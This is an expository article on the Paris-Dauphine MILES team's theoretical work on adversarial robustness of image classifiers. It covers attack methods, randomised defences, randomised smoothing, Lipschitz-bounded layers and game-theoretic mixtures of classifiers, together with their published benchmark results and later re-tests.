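# Jamal Atif, the MILES team at Paris-Dauphine and the theory of adversarial robustness

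## Adversarial examples and the Dauphine team

Adversarial robustness is the study of how machine learning models behave when someone alters their inputs to make them fail. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. From 2019, the machine learning team MILES at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL, around the professors Jamal Atif and Yann Chevaleyre, studied what can be proved about classifiers under attack. Three doctoral students, Rafael Pinot, Laurent Meunier and Alexandre Araujo, did much of the work.

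### Attacks and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, a paper that Vérine and Delattre still teach from at Dauphine (*Projet IA*, 2025). A neural network labelled a photograph "panda" with about 58% confidence. The researchers then added a faint speckled pattern, no stronger than the smallest step an eight-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the network labelled the new one "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

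The pattern looks like noise, but the researchers computed it. A network learns by adjusting its internal weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when its answer is far from the correct label. An attacker with a copy of the network can hold the weights still and adjust the image instead, so as to push the loss up. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small nudge raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by the same small amount ε in that direction:

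x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. A stronger method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, brings the image back within the allowed distance of the original.

That allowed distance is the perturbation budget, which researchers usually measure in the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The difference is easiest to see on CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs that the field uses for most of its tests. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one number. Under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the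 square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its usual budget is 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to change one number by half its range, or spread it evenly and change every number by only about 2.3 steps.

A perturbation can satisfy the ℓ∞ limit but not the ℓ2 limit, or the reverse. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over the ℓ2 limit, while heavily altering a single pixel can stay within the ℓ2 limit but exceed the ℓ∞ one. A defence built for one norm may therefore not work for the other, and a robustness figure means little without the norm and the perturbation size.

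### Risk with an attacker in it

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, start from the usual definition of a classifier's risk, its expected error rate. Let h be the classifier and let (x, y) be an input and its true label, drawn at random from the cases the classifier will meet. Then

Risk(h) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. With a budget α for the attacker, the adversarial risk is

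Risk_α(h) = E[ sup over ‖τ‖ ≤ α of 1{h(x + τ) ≠ y} ]

For a given input, the supremum over all perturbations τ within the budget equals 1 if at least one of them makes the classifier err, and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages these worst cases over all inputs. Because the supremum is inside the expectation, the attacker sees each input first and can choose a different perturbation for each. If the order were reversed, the attacker would have to use the same perturbation for every input, which is much harder.

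An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so adversarial risk is never lower than ordinary risk. The two are easy to make equal with a useless classifier, such as one that answers "horse" to every input. Its answer never changes under attack, but with ten equally common classes it is wrong 90% of the time, attacked or not. *On the impact of randomization on robustness in machine learning* (Pinot, 2020) uses such constant classifiers to frame the real problem as achieving robustness and accuracy together.

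Experimenters usually report robust accuracy, which is one minus the adversarial risk. For a standard network, it can fall to zero. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured 0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that had 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Nobody can compute the supremum for a large network by trying every perturbation, because the allowed changes form a region in 3,072 dimensions. Experimenters instead run a collection of strong attacks and count a picture as safe if all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better, undiscovered attack may exist.

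### Defences and how they fell, 2013 to 2018

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the phenomenon in deep networks in 2013. Goodfellow and his co-authors followed in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method and with the most direct of defences, adversarial training: attack the network while it is learning, and train it on the adversarial examples that result. Aleksander Madry and colleagues strengthened the recipe in 2017 by using PGD for the attack. In the notation above, adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

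min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum corresponds to the supremum in the adversarial risk, but uses a smooth loss in place of the all-or-nothing error so that gradients exist. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step using a ten-step attack to search for this maximum takes about nine times as much computation as a regular one.

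Other researchers looked for defences that needed less computation. Some tried to reconstruct a clean image before classifying it. Others added randomness. One entry in a defence competition at the 2017 NIPS conference applied a random geometric transformation to each image before classifying it, while later proposals randomly switched off units inside the network or added Gaussian noise to its layers. Many of these defences withstood the attacks of the time but did badly under more serious testing. In 2019, Pinot and colleagues cited a thorough evaluation in which known attacks easily broke most defences, and reported that adversarial training had performed best on average.

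Obfuscated gradients were a common reason for the failures. Some defences made the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by adding a processing step with no meaningful derivative. PGD then failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. An attacker who knew about the extra step could work around it. This led to the demand for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence, because an attack's success against earlier networks is little evidence of how well it tests a new defence.

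Random defences needed a particular adaptation. If the network draws fresh noise for every query, the gradient from one draw is a poor guide to the next, and an attacker who follows it may be chasing noise. Anish Athalye and colleagues supplied the remedy, expectation over transformation. The attacker runs the defended network many times on the same image, averages the gradients over the draws, and follows the average:

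(1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f_i(x), y)

where f₁, …, fₙ are n random draws of the network. As n grows, this approaches the gradient of the expected loss, and the resulting perturbation is one that hurts the network on average over its noise. Randomness that only blurred the attacker's view gives no protection against this. Randomness that changes what the classifier does near an input might still give some, and Pinot and colleagues tested their own noisy networks this way for that reason.

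Testing has since become more systematic. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still starts its robustness evaluation from a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which includes adaptive attacks, several kinds of attack, and a check that each attack has converged. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings released in 2020, automatically covers much of that list and is now the usual test, but it is not adaptive. Even a perfect checklist could not prove that a model is robust, because the failure of some attacks does not show that all attacks would fail.

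A theorem that limits how far a classifier's output can move when its input moves by at most α covers even attacks that nobody has invented. Theory could also address whether random defences had lost because their designers chose poor ones or because randomness cannot help at all, a question that experiments were badly placed to answer in 2018. As Pinot and colleagues complained, most random defences had no formal justification. Their designers had not shown why one kind of noise should work better than another, or how much it would reduce accuracy.

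### The yardstick today

Accuracies from 2019 or 2020 look low beside current ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, among the 98 models the public ranking RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the most robust keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and the average is 53.44%. Even the most robust model is less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary classifier, scoring 93.6% against 99.5%.

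The record has risen slowly, from about 71% to the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024. In 2025, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 74.97% with a different kind of network. However, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first. The competing models are within about two points of each other, so 75% is an adequate reference.

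Part of the missing 25 points comes from the test itself, because an attack on a robust network at this budget sometimes changes the picture so much that the old label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data, fitted curves to the results and estimated that robust accuracy levels off near 90% whatever the computing power. They also showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best model, including a "horse" that no longer looked like one to them, and estimated that people would score only about 90% on the test. The human study was small, but if it is roughly right, the gap between machines and people is nearer 15 points than 25. By the same estimates, closing that gap through scale alone would take some 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

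### MILES and its three theses

MILES stands for Machine Intelligence and Learning Systems, and the team's website lists Atif as the contact (croyer, 2024, *MILES @ IJCAI 2024*). The team belongs to LAMSADE, a research laboratory at Dauphine, and draws members from all of the laboratory's groups. Their backgrounds are in theoretical computer science, applied mathematics, game theory and decision aiding (LAMSADE, *Machine learning*). The team's published research interests include robustness against adversarial attacks, listed next to differential privacy, and online learning, listed with game theory.

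The team drew on both differential privacy and game theory. Differential privacy adds noise to a computation so that its output reveals little about any one person's data. Pinot started in this field. His publication list, *Research Interests*, begins with a 2017 master's thesis on releasing a graph's minimum spanning tree under differential privacy and a 2018 paper with Atif on clustering graphs under the same constraint. When he turned to adversarial examples, he already had tools for proving that a noisy output changes little when its input changes little. Game theory let the team treat attacker and classifier as two players with opposed interests.

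Atif and Chevaleyre are both full professors, according to LAMSADE's *Permanent members*. Pinot lists five papers on adversarial examples with Dauphine colleagues between 2019 and 2022. Atif is an author of all five, and Chevaleyre of the four from 2020 onwards. By January 2020, Chevaleyre was also offering a doctoral topic with Benjamin Negrevergne, an associate professor at LAMSADE, and Fabrice Rossi of the neighbouring laboratory CEREMADE. The topic, *Génération d’exemples adversariaux pour les réseaux de neurones inversibles* (2020), was on making adversarial examples for neural networks that can run backwards.

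Pinot finished his thesis first, in 2020, with *On the impact of randomization on robustness in machine learning*. His outside partner was the LIST institute of the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy commission, where his co-author Cédric Gouy-Pailler worked. Pinot lists eight jury members without saying who supervised him. French juries normally include the supervisors, so Atif and Gouy-Pailler, who were both on the jury, are the most likely. Chevaleyre was not on it, although he had co-written a paper with Pinot that year.

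Araujo defended his thesis, *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, on 1 June 2021. Its title page lists Atif as director and Chevaleyre and Negrevergne as co-supervisors. The consulting firm Wavestone funded the work. Half of the thesis is about robustness, and the other half is about making networks smaller. In his acknowledgements, Araujo thanks his three supervisors for being available to talk every day, which he says few doctoral students can claim.

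Meunier's thesis, *Adversarial attacks: a theoretical journey* (2022), came last, also at PSL, the university that Dauphine belongs to. His outside partner was Facebook AI Research in Paris. The thesis's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, doesn't list supervisors or the exact date of the defence. Atif and Chevaleyre were both his co-authors in 2021 and 2022, so they are plausible supervisors, but co-authorship doesn't establish who formally supervised him.

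The three students had begun working together well before any of them defended his thesis. Their names come first on the 2019 paper on randomisation, which lists both Dauphine and an outside partner as each student's affiliations. Araujo reprinted the paper as an appendix to his thesis.

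## Guarantees from random noise and bounded sensitivity, 2019 to 2026

### A distribution in place of a label

A network that adds fresh random noise to each photograph before classifying it may label the same picture "horse" on one run and "deer" on the next, but the probability of each label stays the same. Pinot and colleagues based their 2019 theory on these probabilities. They call a randomised classifier robust if any two inputs within the perturbation budget of each other give similar output distributions, so an attacker can change the probabilities only slightly.

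One way to measure closeness is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It suits classification, because it directly limits how much an attack can raise the chance of an error, but it is hard to compute for a network. Pinot and colleagues therefore worked mainly with the Rényi divergence. For two distributions with densities g₁ and g₂, the divergence of order λ > 1 is

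D_λ = 1/(λ − 1) · log ∫ g₂(y) · (g₁(y)/g₂(y))^λ dy

The Rényi divergence is zero when the distributions coincide, and a higher λ gives more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under g₁ than under g₂. As λ approaches 1, it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is closely related to the usual training loss. The Rényi divergence has a simple formula for Gaussian noise, and when it is small, the total variation is small too.

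The rest of the network could be a problem, since deep networks can magnify small differences enormously. The data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, takes care of this. Applying the same fixed function to two random quantities can't make their distributions easier to tell apart. The layers after the noise are such a function, so they can't undo the guarantee, however sensitive they are. Only the layers before the noise matter. Let Δ be their sensitivity, the farthest that an attack of size α can move the numbers to which the network adds noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the output distributions differ by at most

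ε = λΔ² / (2σ²)

If the noise is added directly to the image, Δ equals α. The theorem also covers Laplace noise and the rest of the exponential family, with different expressions for ε.

Differential privacy works the same way, with two databases that differ in one person's record as the inputs. The designer matches the noise to the sensitivity of the computation. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had already used this link to defend networks. Pinot and colleagues extended the approach to more kinds of noise and added a bound on how much an attack can reduce accuracy.

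### How much accuracy an attack can cost

The 2019 bound uses the Shannon entropy H of the classifier's answer, which is 0 if the answer is always the same and log K if all K classes are equally likely:

Risk_α − Risk ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · E[e^(−H)]

The bound comes from comparing two runs of the classifier, one on the original picture and one on the attacked picture. The attack can only have done harm if the two answers differ, and they agree with probability at least e^(−ε−H).

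If the noise on the image has σ = 0.5, λ = 1, and H = 0.2 for every input, then an attack of size 0.1 gives ε = 0.02 and a loss of at most 1 − e^(−0.22), or about 0.20. An attack of size 0.5 gives ε = 0.5 and a loss of at most about 0.50. At size 0 the true loss is zero, but the bound is still 0.18, because it includes chance disagreements between two independent runs on the same unaltered picture.

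In the journal version, *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2022), Pinot, Meunier and colleagues removed this defect by computing the total variation between two Gaussians directly. The loss is at most 2Φ(α/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the same example, this bound is 0 for attacks of size 0, about 0.08 for size 0.1 and about 0.38 for size 0.5. On CIFAR-10, they reported an accuracy of over 0.82 on unaltered pictures and a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so those attacks have size 0.25 on the more common scale from 0 to 1, which is half the usual ℓ2 attack size.

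In the 2019 tests, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell from about 95% to 82% as the noise level σ rose from 0.01 to 0.5. With more noise, the guaranteed accuracy started lower but fell more slowly as the attack grew. The journal version also gives a bound on the gap between training error and test error. That bound depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the training pictures, a number that can grow exponentially with the dimension, and Pinot and colleagues concede that the bound may then be too large to be informative.

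### The 2019 tests

In practice the noisy networks did far better than their guarantees. With Gaussian noise of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network kept 58.7% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and 48.9% under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for small ℓ2 changes. An adversarially trained network kept 45.6% and 46.8%, but it was more accurate on unaltered pictures. The fairer comparison is with noise of 0.32, where both networks were about 87% accurate on unaltered pictures. The noisy network still did better under attack, with 56.6% under PGD and 51.2% under C&W.

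These results probably overstate the protection that noise gives. The attacker used expectation over transformation but averaged only 80 noise samples at each step, and Pinot and colleagues concede that much larger samples would weaken the results. In the same tests, an undefended network kept 38.4% accuracy under PGD, but it kept 0% when Araujo and other members of the team attacked the same architecture a year later with 200 steps and ten restarts. The two attacks may not have had the same budget, but the difference suggests that the 2019 attack was weak. The accuracy of adversarial training was only about three points lower in the later paper. It is unknown how much accuracy the noisy networks would have lost under the later attack, though it could not have fallen below the theorem's bound.

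### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses the same noise to build a different classifier. Instead of giving one random answer, it runs the network on many noisy copies of the picture and returns the majority answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues worked out in 2019 how large an attack such a vote can withstand. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, write the two-class version as

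r = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

Here p is the probability that the network gives a given answer under noise, and τ is the threshold p must stay above (½ for a majority vote). If p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, no change to the input with ℓ2 norm below about 0.64 can alter the vote.

The journal version of Pinot's theory leads to a similar guarantee through a simpler argument. If an attack can shift the output distribution by at most ε in total variation, the leading class stays ahead as long as its lead is at least 2ε. For p = 0.9 against 0.1, this argument gives a radius of about 0.52. Cohen's radius is larger because his proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on statistical tests, to find the exact worst case among all classifiers with the same p.

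Smoothing gives a stable answer and a certificate for each image. Pinot's classifier gives a random answer and a guarantee on average accuracy, but it needs only one run of the network. In *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) propose a network that needs no noise as an alternative to smoothing. They note that smoothing often takes hundreds of runs to label one image, and that its certificates hold only with high probability. They also cite a proof that, for a given noise distribution, the largest certifiable radius shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows.

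### From a score margin to a certified radius

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input, so an attack of ℓ2 length ε moves the list of scores by at most Lε. At worst the attack pushes the correct class down and its closest rival up at the same time, which reduces the lead by at most √2 · Lε. If the lead, or margin, is M, the answer is therefore safe from every attack shorter than

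r = M / (√2 · L)

Suppose "horse" scores 0.9, "deer" 0.2 and every other class lower, so the margin is 0.7. If L = 1, the certified radius is about 0.49, close to the usual ℓ2 budget. If L = 10, it is about 0.05.

Computing L exactly for a whole network is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers is easier and gives an upper bound on L, but the bound is often loose. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a product above 3,300, and the horse's certified radius drops to 0.00015. Useful certificates need layers with small constants, and training such layers requires an efficient way to measure those constants.

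### Araujo's bound for convolutions

Most layers of an image network are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. This operation is linear, so it is equivalent to multiplying by one large matrix. Each row of that matrix holds the same few weights, shifted by one place, so the entries repeat along the diagonals, making it a Toeplitz matrix. For a two-dimensional picture, the matrix consists of Toeplitz blocks that themselves repeat along the diagonals. A 3 × 3 kernel on a single-channel picture of 32 × 32 pixels corresponds to a matrix with about a million entries but only nine different weights.

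The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its matrix. The usual tool for computing it, the power method, multiplies by the matrix over and over, which is slow when training has to repeat it at every step. Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2020), in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, used Fourier analysis instead. They turned the kernel k into a function of two frequencies,

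f(ω₁, ω₂) = Σ k(h₁, h₂) · e^(i(h₁ω₁ + h₂ω₂))

and proved that the largest absolute value of f is at least as large as the matrix's largest singular value. A one-dimensional case makes this concrete. The kernel (−1, 2, −1), which responds to edges, gives f(ω) = 2 − 2 cos ω. Its maximum is 4, at the frequency of a signal that alternates between high and low at every pixel. The exact constant for a row of 32 pixels is about 3.99.

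Layers with many input and output channels have one such function for each pair of input and output channels. For each output channel, the calculation adds up the squares of these functions over the input channels and takes the maximum over the frequencies. The bound is the square root of the sum of those maxima. It doesn't depend on the size of the picture, but it gets closer to the true value as the picture grows. In one test with a six-channel kernel, the difference was 0.012 for pictures 50 pixels wide.

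Araujo and colleagues estimated the maximum by trying a grid of ten by ten frequencies. On 20 kernels with 32 channels from a trained network, the estimate averaged 98.4% of the true value and took 0.63 milliseconds, against 97.2% and 4.93 milliseconds for the power method. The grid can miss the peak, so the estimate is not a strict upper bound. According to a result they cite, multiplying it by 1.25 would give an upper bound for a 3 × 3 kernel. The small error hardly matters for training, but a certificate would need the correction.

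They used the estimate to penalise large constants during adversarial training, then attacked the resulting CIFAR-10 networks with the 200-step PGD described above and a C&W attack with a fixed ℓ2 limit. The penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 42.6% to 45.7%, and under C&W at size 0.8 from 33.4% to 43.8%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 86.4% to 80.8%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the gains were smaller, but accuracy on unaltered pictures rose slightly, from 50.9% to 51.9%. The robustness figures all come from attacks, and the paper offers no certificates.

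The larger gain under ℓ2 attack makes sense because the adversarial training used ℓ∞ attacks, while the penalty limits ℓ2 magnification. Another paper reprinted in the thesis found that ℓ∞ adversarial training had moved most adversarial examples outside the ℓ∞ limit without increasing their ℓ2 distance from the original image. In the other half of his thesis, Araujo used circulant matrices, a type of Toeplitz matrix, to shrink networks. The resulting networks were more accurate than others built from structured matrices and had half as many weights as the next best.

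### Layers that cannot magnify

A penalty only discourages large Lipschitz constants. Researchers next designed layers whose constant is at most 1 whatever their weights, so that the constant of the whole network is at most 1. The simplest method, dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, tends to make gradients shrink in deep networks. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve lengths, but keeping them orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation.

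Meunier and colleagues found another design by treating the network as motion through time. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input, much like one small step in the simulation of a moving object. If the motion always runs downhill on a convex surface, such as a bowl, two objects never get farther apart. The same holds for a simulation in steps, provided that the steps are not too long. Working out the longest safe step gave their convex potential layer, written here in the notation of the 2023 paper discussed below:

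z = x − (2/‖W‖²) · W · ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here W is the weight matrix, ‖W‖ is its largest singular value, and b is a vector of offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes −|x|. This folds the number line at zero, so the distance between two points shrinks if they are on opposite sides of zero and otherwise stays the same. The same framework reproduces two earlier orthogonal layers as different ways of simulating a rotation.

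Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, then showed that one condition lies behind most of these designs. Choose a diagonal matrix T such that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. Then both of these layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1:

z = W T^(−1/2) x + b

z = x − 2 W T⁻¹ · ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Setting every diagonal entry of T to ‖W‖² turns the first formula into division by the largest singular value and the second into the convex potential layer. If W is orthogonal, T can be the identity matrix. Setting each diagonal entry to the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of WᵀW gives the almost-orthogonal layer (AOL), which Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert proposed in 2022. Araujo and colleagues added trainable weights to make this last choice of T more flexible, and called the result the SDP-based Lipschitz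 layer (SLL), after semidefinite programming.

They first reported that SLL had the highest certified accuracy at every radius. That was wrong. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 0.000001 to a denominator, and with that addition the layer could magnify its input after all. Kai Hu and his co-authors found the problem, and Araujo's team published a correction in October 2023. The theorem was unaffected, but SLL lost its lead on CIFAR-10 at all but the smallest radius:

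| Network, CIFAR-10 | Unaltered pictures | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential layer, extra large | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% | – |
| AOL, large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| SLL, extra large, as first published | 73.3% | 65.8% | 58.4% | 51.3% | 27.3% |
| SLL, extra large, corrected | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 20.6% |

The corrected SLL still beat AOL on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Pinot's guarantee of 45% was for a radius of 0.25 on this scale. At a slightly larger radius, 72/255, the convex potential network certified 48% and AOL 56%, each with a single run and no randomness.

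Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, and the true figure may be well above it. For the smallest SLL network, whose results the correction barely changed, the certificates covered 45% of pictures at 108/255, while the network still classified 57% correctly under AutoAttack, so the true value lies between the two. Certificates also cover much smaller attacks than the best adversarially trained networks face in tests. To cover every ℓ∞ change of 8/255, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 1.74, and even at a radius of 1 the best valid result in the table is below 24%.

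### Delattre's work on bounds and smoothing

Blaise Delattre, a doctoral student in MILES, was an author of both papers on Lipschitz layers and later connected this work with smoothing. In 2023 he returned to Araujo's problem of bounding a convolution, this time with Gram matrices. Multiplying a matrix by its transpose squares its singular values, so after a few repetitions the largest one dominates and is easy to estimate. Delattre defended his thesis, *Lipschitz-constrained neural networks and certified robustness*, on 20 June 2025, under Alexandre Allauzen and Quentin Barthélemy.

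His 2024 paper with Araujo, Barthélemy and another co-author, *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, concerns a practical weakness of smoothing. The defender can only estimate the probability p from a limited number of noisy copies, and must allow for sampling error. If 90% of 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.56. With only 100 copies it falls to about 0.38. Scores that vary less need fewer copies, and under Gaussian noise the variance of a score is at most σ²L², so a small Lipschitz constant L helps. But lowering L also tends to reduce the margin between classes, which reduces the radius.

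The 2026 paper by Delattre and colleagues extends smoothing to inputs that combine text and images. A harmless photograph and a harmless caption can be hateful together, and an attacker can alter both. Certifying the two parts separately doesn't work, because changes to the photograph and caption that are each too small to alter the classification alone may alter it together. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly changes the words, then looks for the worst case over both.

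The difficulty comes from the text. Smoothing certificates rank noisy inputs by how much more likely the attack makes them. With text alone, many inputs tie, and no single threshold separates them cleanly. Delattre and colleagues proved that the continuous noise on the image breaks these ties, leaving one threshold to compute. If only the image changes, their certificate reduces to the Gaussian formula given earlier.

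A safety filter can also use a τ well below ½, because its users mainly want harmful inputs to stay flagged. With p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the certified radius doubles to about 1.28, although this threshold would also flag more harmless inputs. The team tested the filter on hateful memes whose image and text were each harmless alone. A comparison method that classifies random fragments of the image and text certified none of these memes.

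## The game between attacker and classifier, 2020 to 2026

### An attacker who has to pay

In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) used a game to study whether a randomised classifier can beat the best deterministic one. A bound on the damage from an attack doesn't settle this question. The defender chooses a classifier h, and the attacker chooses a rule φ that moves each input by at most the perturbation budget. The attacker tries to raise the error rate and the defender tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. A pure equilibrium is a pair (h, φ) in which φ is the best attack on h and h is the best classifier for the inputs that φ produces, so neither player can gain by changing alone.

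If the budget is the attacker's only limit, such a pair can exist. Suppose that horses and deer are spread along a line in two overlapping bell curves of the same shape. An attacker with nothing to lose pushes every input as far as possible towards the other side. Both curves shift inwards, the best dividing point is still the middle, and neither player has a reason to change. Pinot and colleagues thought this attacker unrealistic, because many of the changes achieve nothing. They kept the budget but added a price:

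min over h, max over φ of [ Risk(h, φ) − λ · Ω(φ) ]

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and Ω is either the share of inputs that the attacker moves or the average distance moved.

Even a tiny penalty for making changes to the input rules out a pure equilibrium. Any classifier has a narrow strip just inside the "horse" side of its boundary. The attacker pushes the horses in this strip across the boundary, because a small change is enough to cause an error. Any deer in the strip already get the wrong label, so the attacker leaves them alone to avoid the penalty. After the attack the strip contains only deer, and the defender would do better to relabel it "deer". That moves the boundary, and the same argument applies to the new one. The proof assumes that both animals can occur anywhere, so the strip always contains some deer.

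### Mixing a classifier with its best reply

The second theorem of the 2020 paper concerns mixtures, which pick one of several fixed classifiers at random for each query. For any classifier h₁, let h₂ be the best classifier against the optimal attack on h₁. If the attacker is penalised for each input moved, a mixture of the two that picks h₁ with a probability α greater than both λ and 1 − λ has a strictly lower penalised risk than h₁ alone. A similar theorem covers an attacker whose penalty depends on the distance moved.

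An example with λ = 0.3 and α = 0.8 shows where the gain comes from. In the proof, h₂ is the same as h₁ except that it labels as "deer" a strip on the "horse" side that is as wide as the budget.

- **Deer in the strip:** h₁ always got them wrong. The mixture gets them wrong 80% of the time.
- **Deer just across the boundary:** moving one into the strip used to earn the attacker 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. It now earns 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.
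- **Horses in the strip:** the attacker can still push them across the boundary and earn 0.7, as before.
- **Horses farther in:** the attacker could now push them into the strip, but this would work only 20% of the time and cost 0.3, so it isn't worth doing.

The mixture gains because the attacker incurs the full penalty for an attack that works only some of the time. The gain is at most 1 − α per input. The theorem's condition keeps 1 − α below λ, so the gain vanishes as the penalty approaches zero.

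Pinot and colleagues also illustrate the idea by counting successful attacks on a small set of points. Against the classifier that is best when nobody attacks, 8 attacks succeed. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents 5 of these attacks but allows 4 new ones, leaving 7. With an equal mixture, 6 of the original 8 attacks work only half the time, and 3 new ones also work half the time, so the average number of successful attacks is 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

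### Boosted Adversarial Training

Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT) is a practical version of this construction. It adversarially trains one network, generates adversarial examples against it, and trains a second network on those examples in the ordinary way. The algorithm uses α for the weight of the second network, although the theorem uses it for the weight of the first classifier. The main results set α = 0.2 in the algorithm, so the first network is used for 80% of the queries.

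On CIFAR-10, the mixture kept 55% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255, against 42% for adversarial training alone. Under a C&W attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.8, the figures were 53% and 35%. The mixture was slightly less accurate on unaltered images, at 80% against 83%. Part of the 13-point gain under PGD came from the choice of first network, which kept 46% by itself. The second network added the other 9 points. When Pinot and colleagues started from the 42% network instead, the mixture reached 52%.

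The theorem doesn't guarantee these gains. It assumes two classes, exact best replies and an attacker who is penalized for perturbing inputs, whereas the PGD experiment used ten classes and trained networks, and limited the size of perturbations without penalizing them. Pinot and colleagues corrected one weakness of the 2019 tests. Because they knew the weight of each network, they could average over the mixture exactly instead of sampling from it. They also warned that BAT came without a certificate of robustness and that better attacks might appear.

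### The re-test

A better attack appeared two years later. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that PGD adapted to a mixture by averaging can miss adversarial examples that exist, even when the mixture consists of simple linear classifiers. They trained their own BAT mixtures and tested them with an attack better suited to mixtures. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the advantage disappeared:

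| Network type | One adversarially trained network | BAT mixture, averaged PGD | BAT mixture, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

The mixtures also did worse than the single network under ℓ2 attacks and on three other image datasets. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the mixing weights, robustness was highest when the first network answered every query.

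In these mixtures the first network answered about 90% of queries. If the second network always failed under attack, the ResNet-20 mixture would keep about 0.9 × 45.7%, or 41%, which is close to the measured 40.7%. For the other four networks, the same estimate is within two points of the measured value. The second network therefore seems to have added almost no robustness.

BAT's measured gain disappeared in this re-test. Dbouk and Shanbhag didn't test the original networks, but their results are consistent enough that those networks are unlikely to be an exception. The theorem still holds under its assumptions, which neither set of experiments met.

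### When both sides randomise

In the 2020 theorem, only the defender could randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) removed the penalty on the attacker and let the attacker choose at random among the allowed changes to each input.

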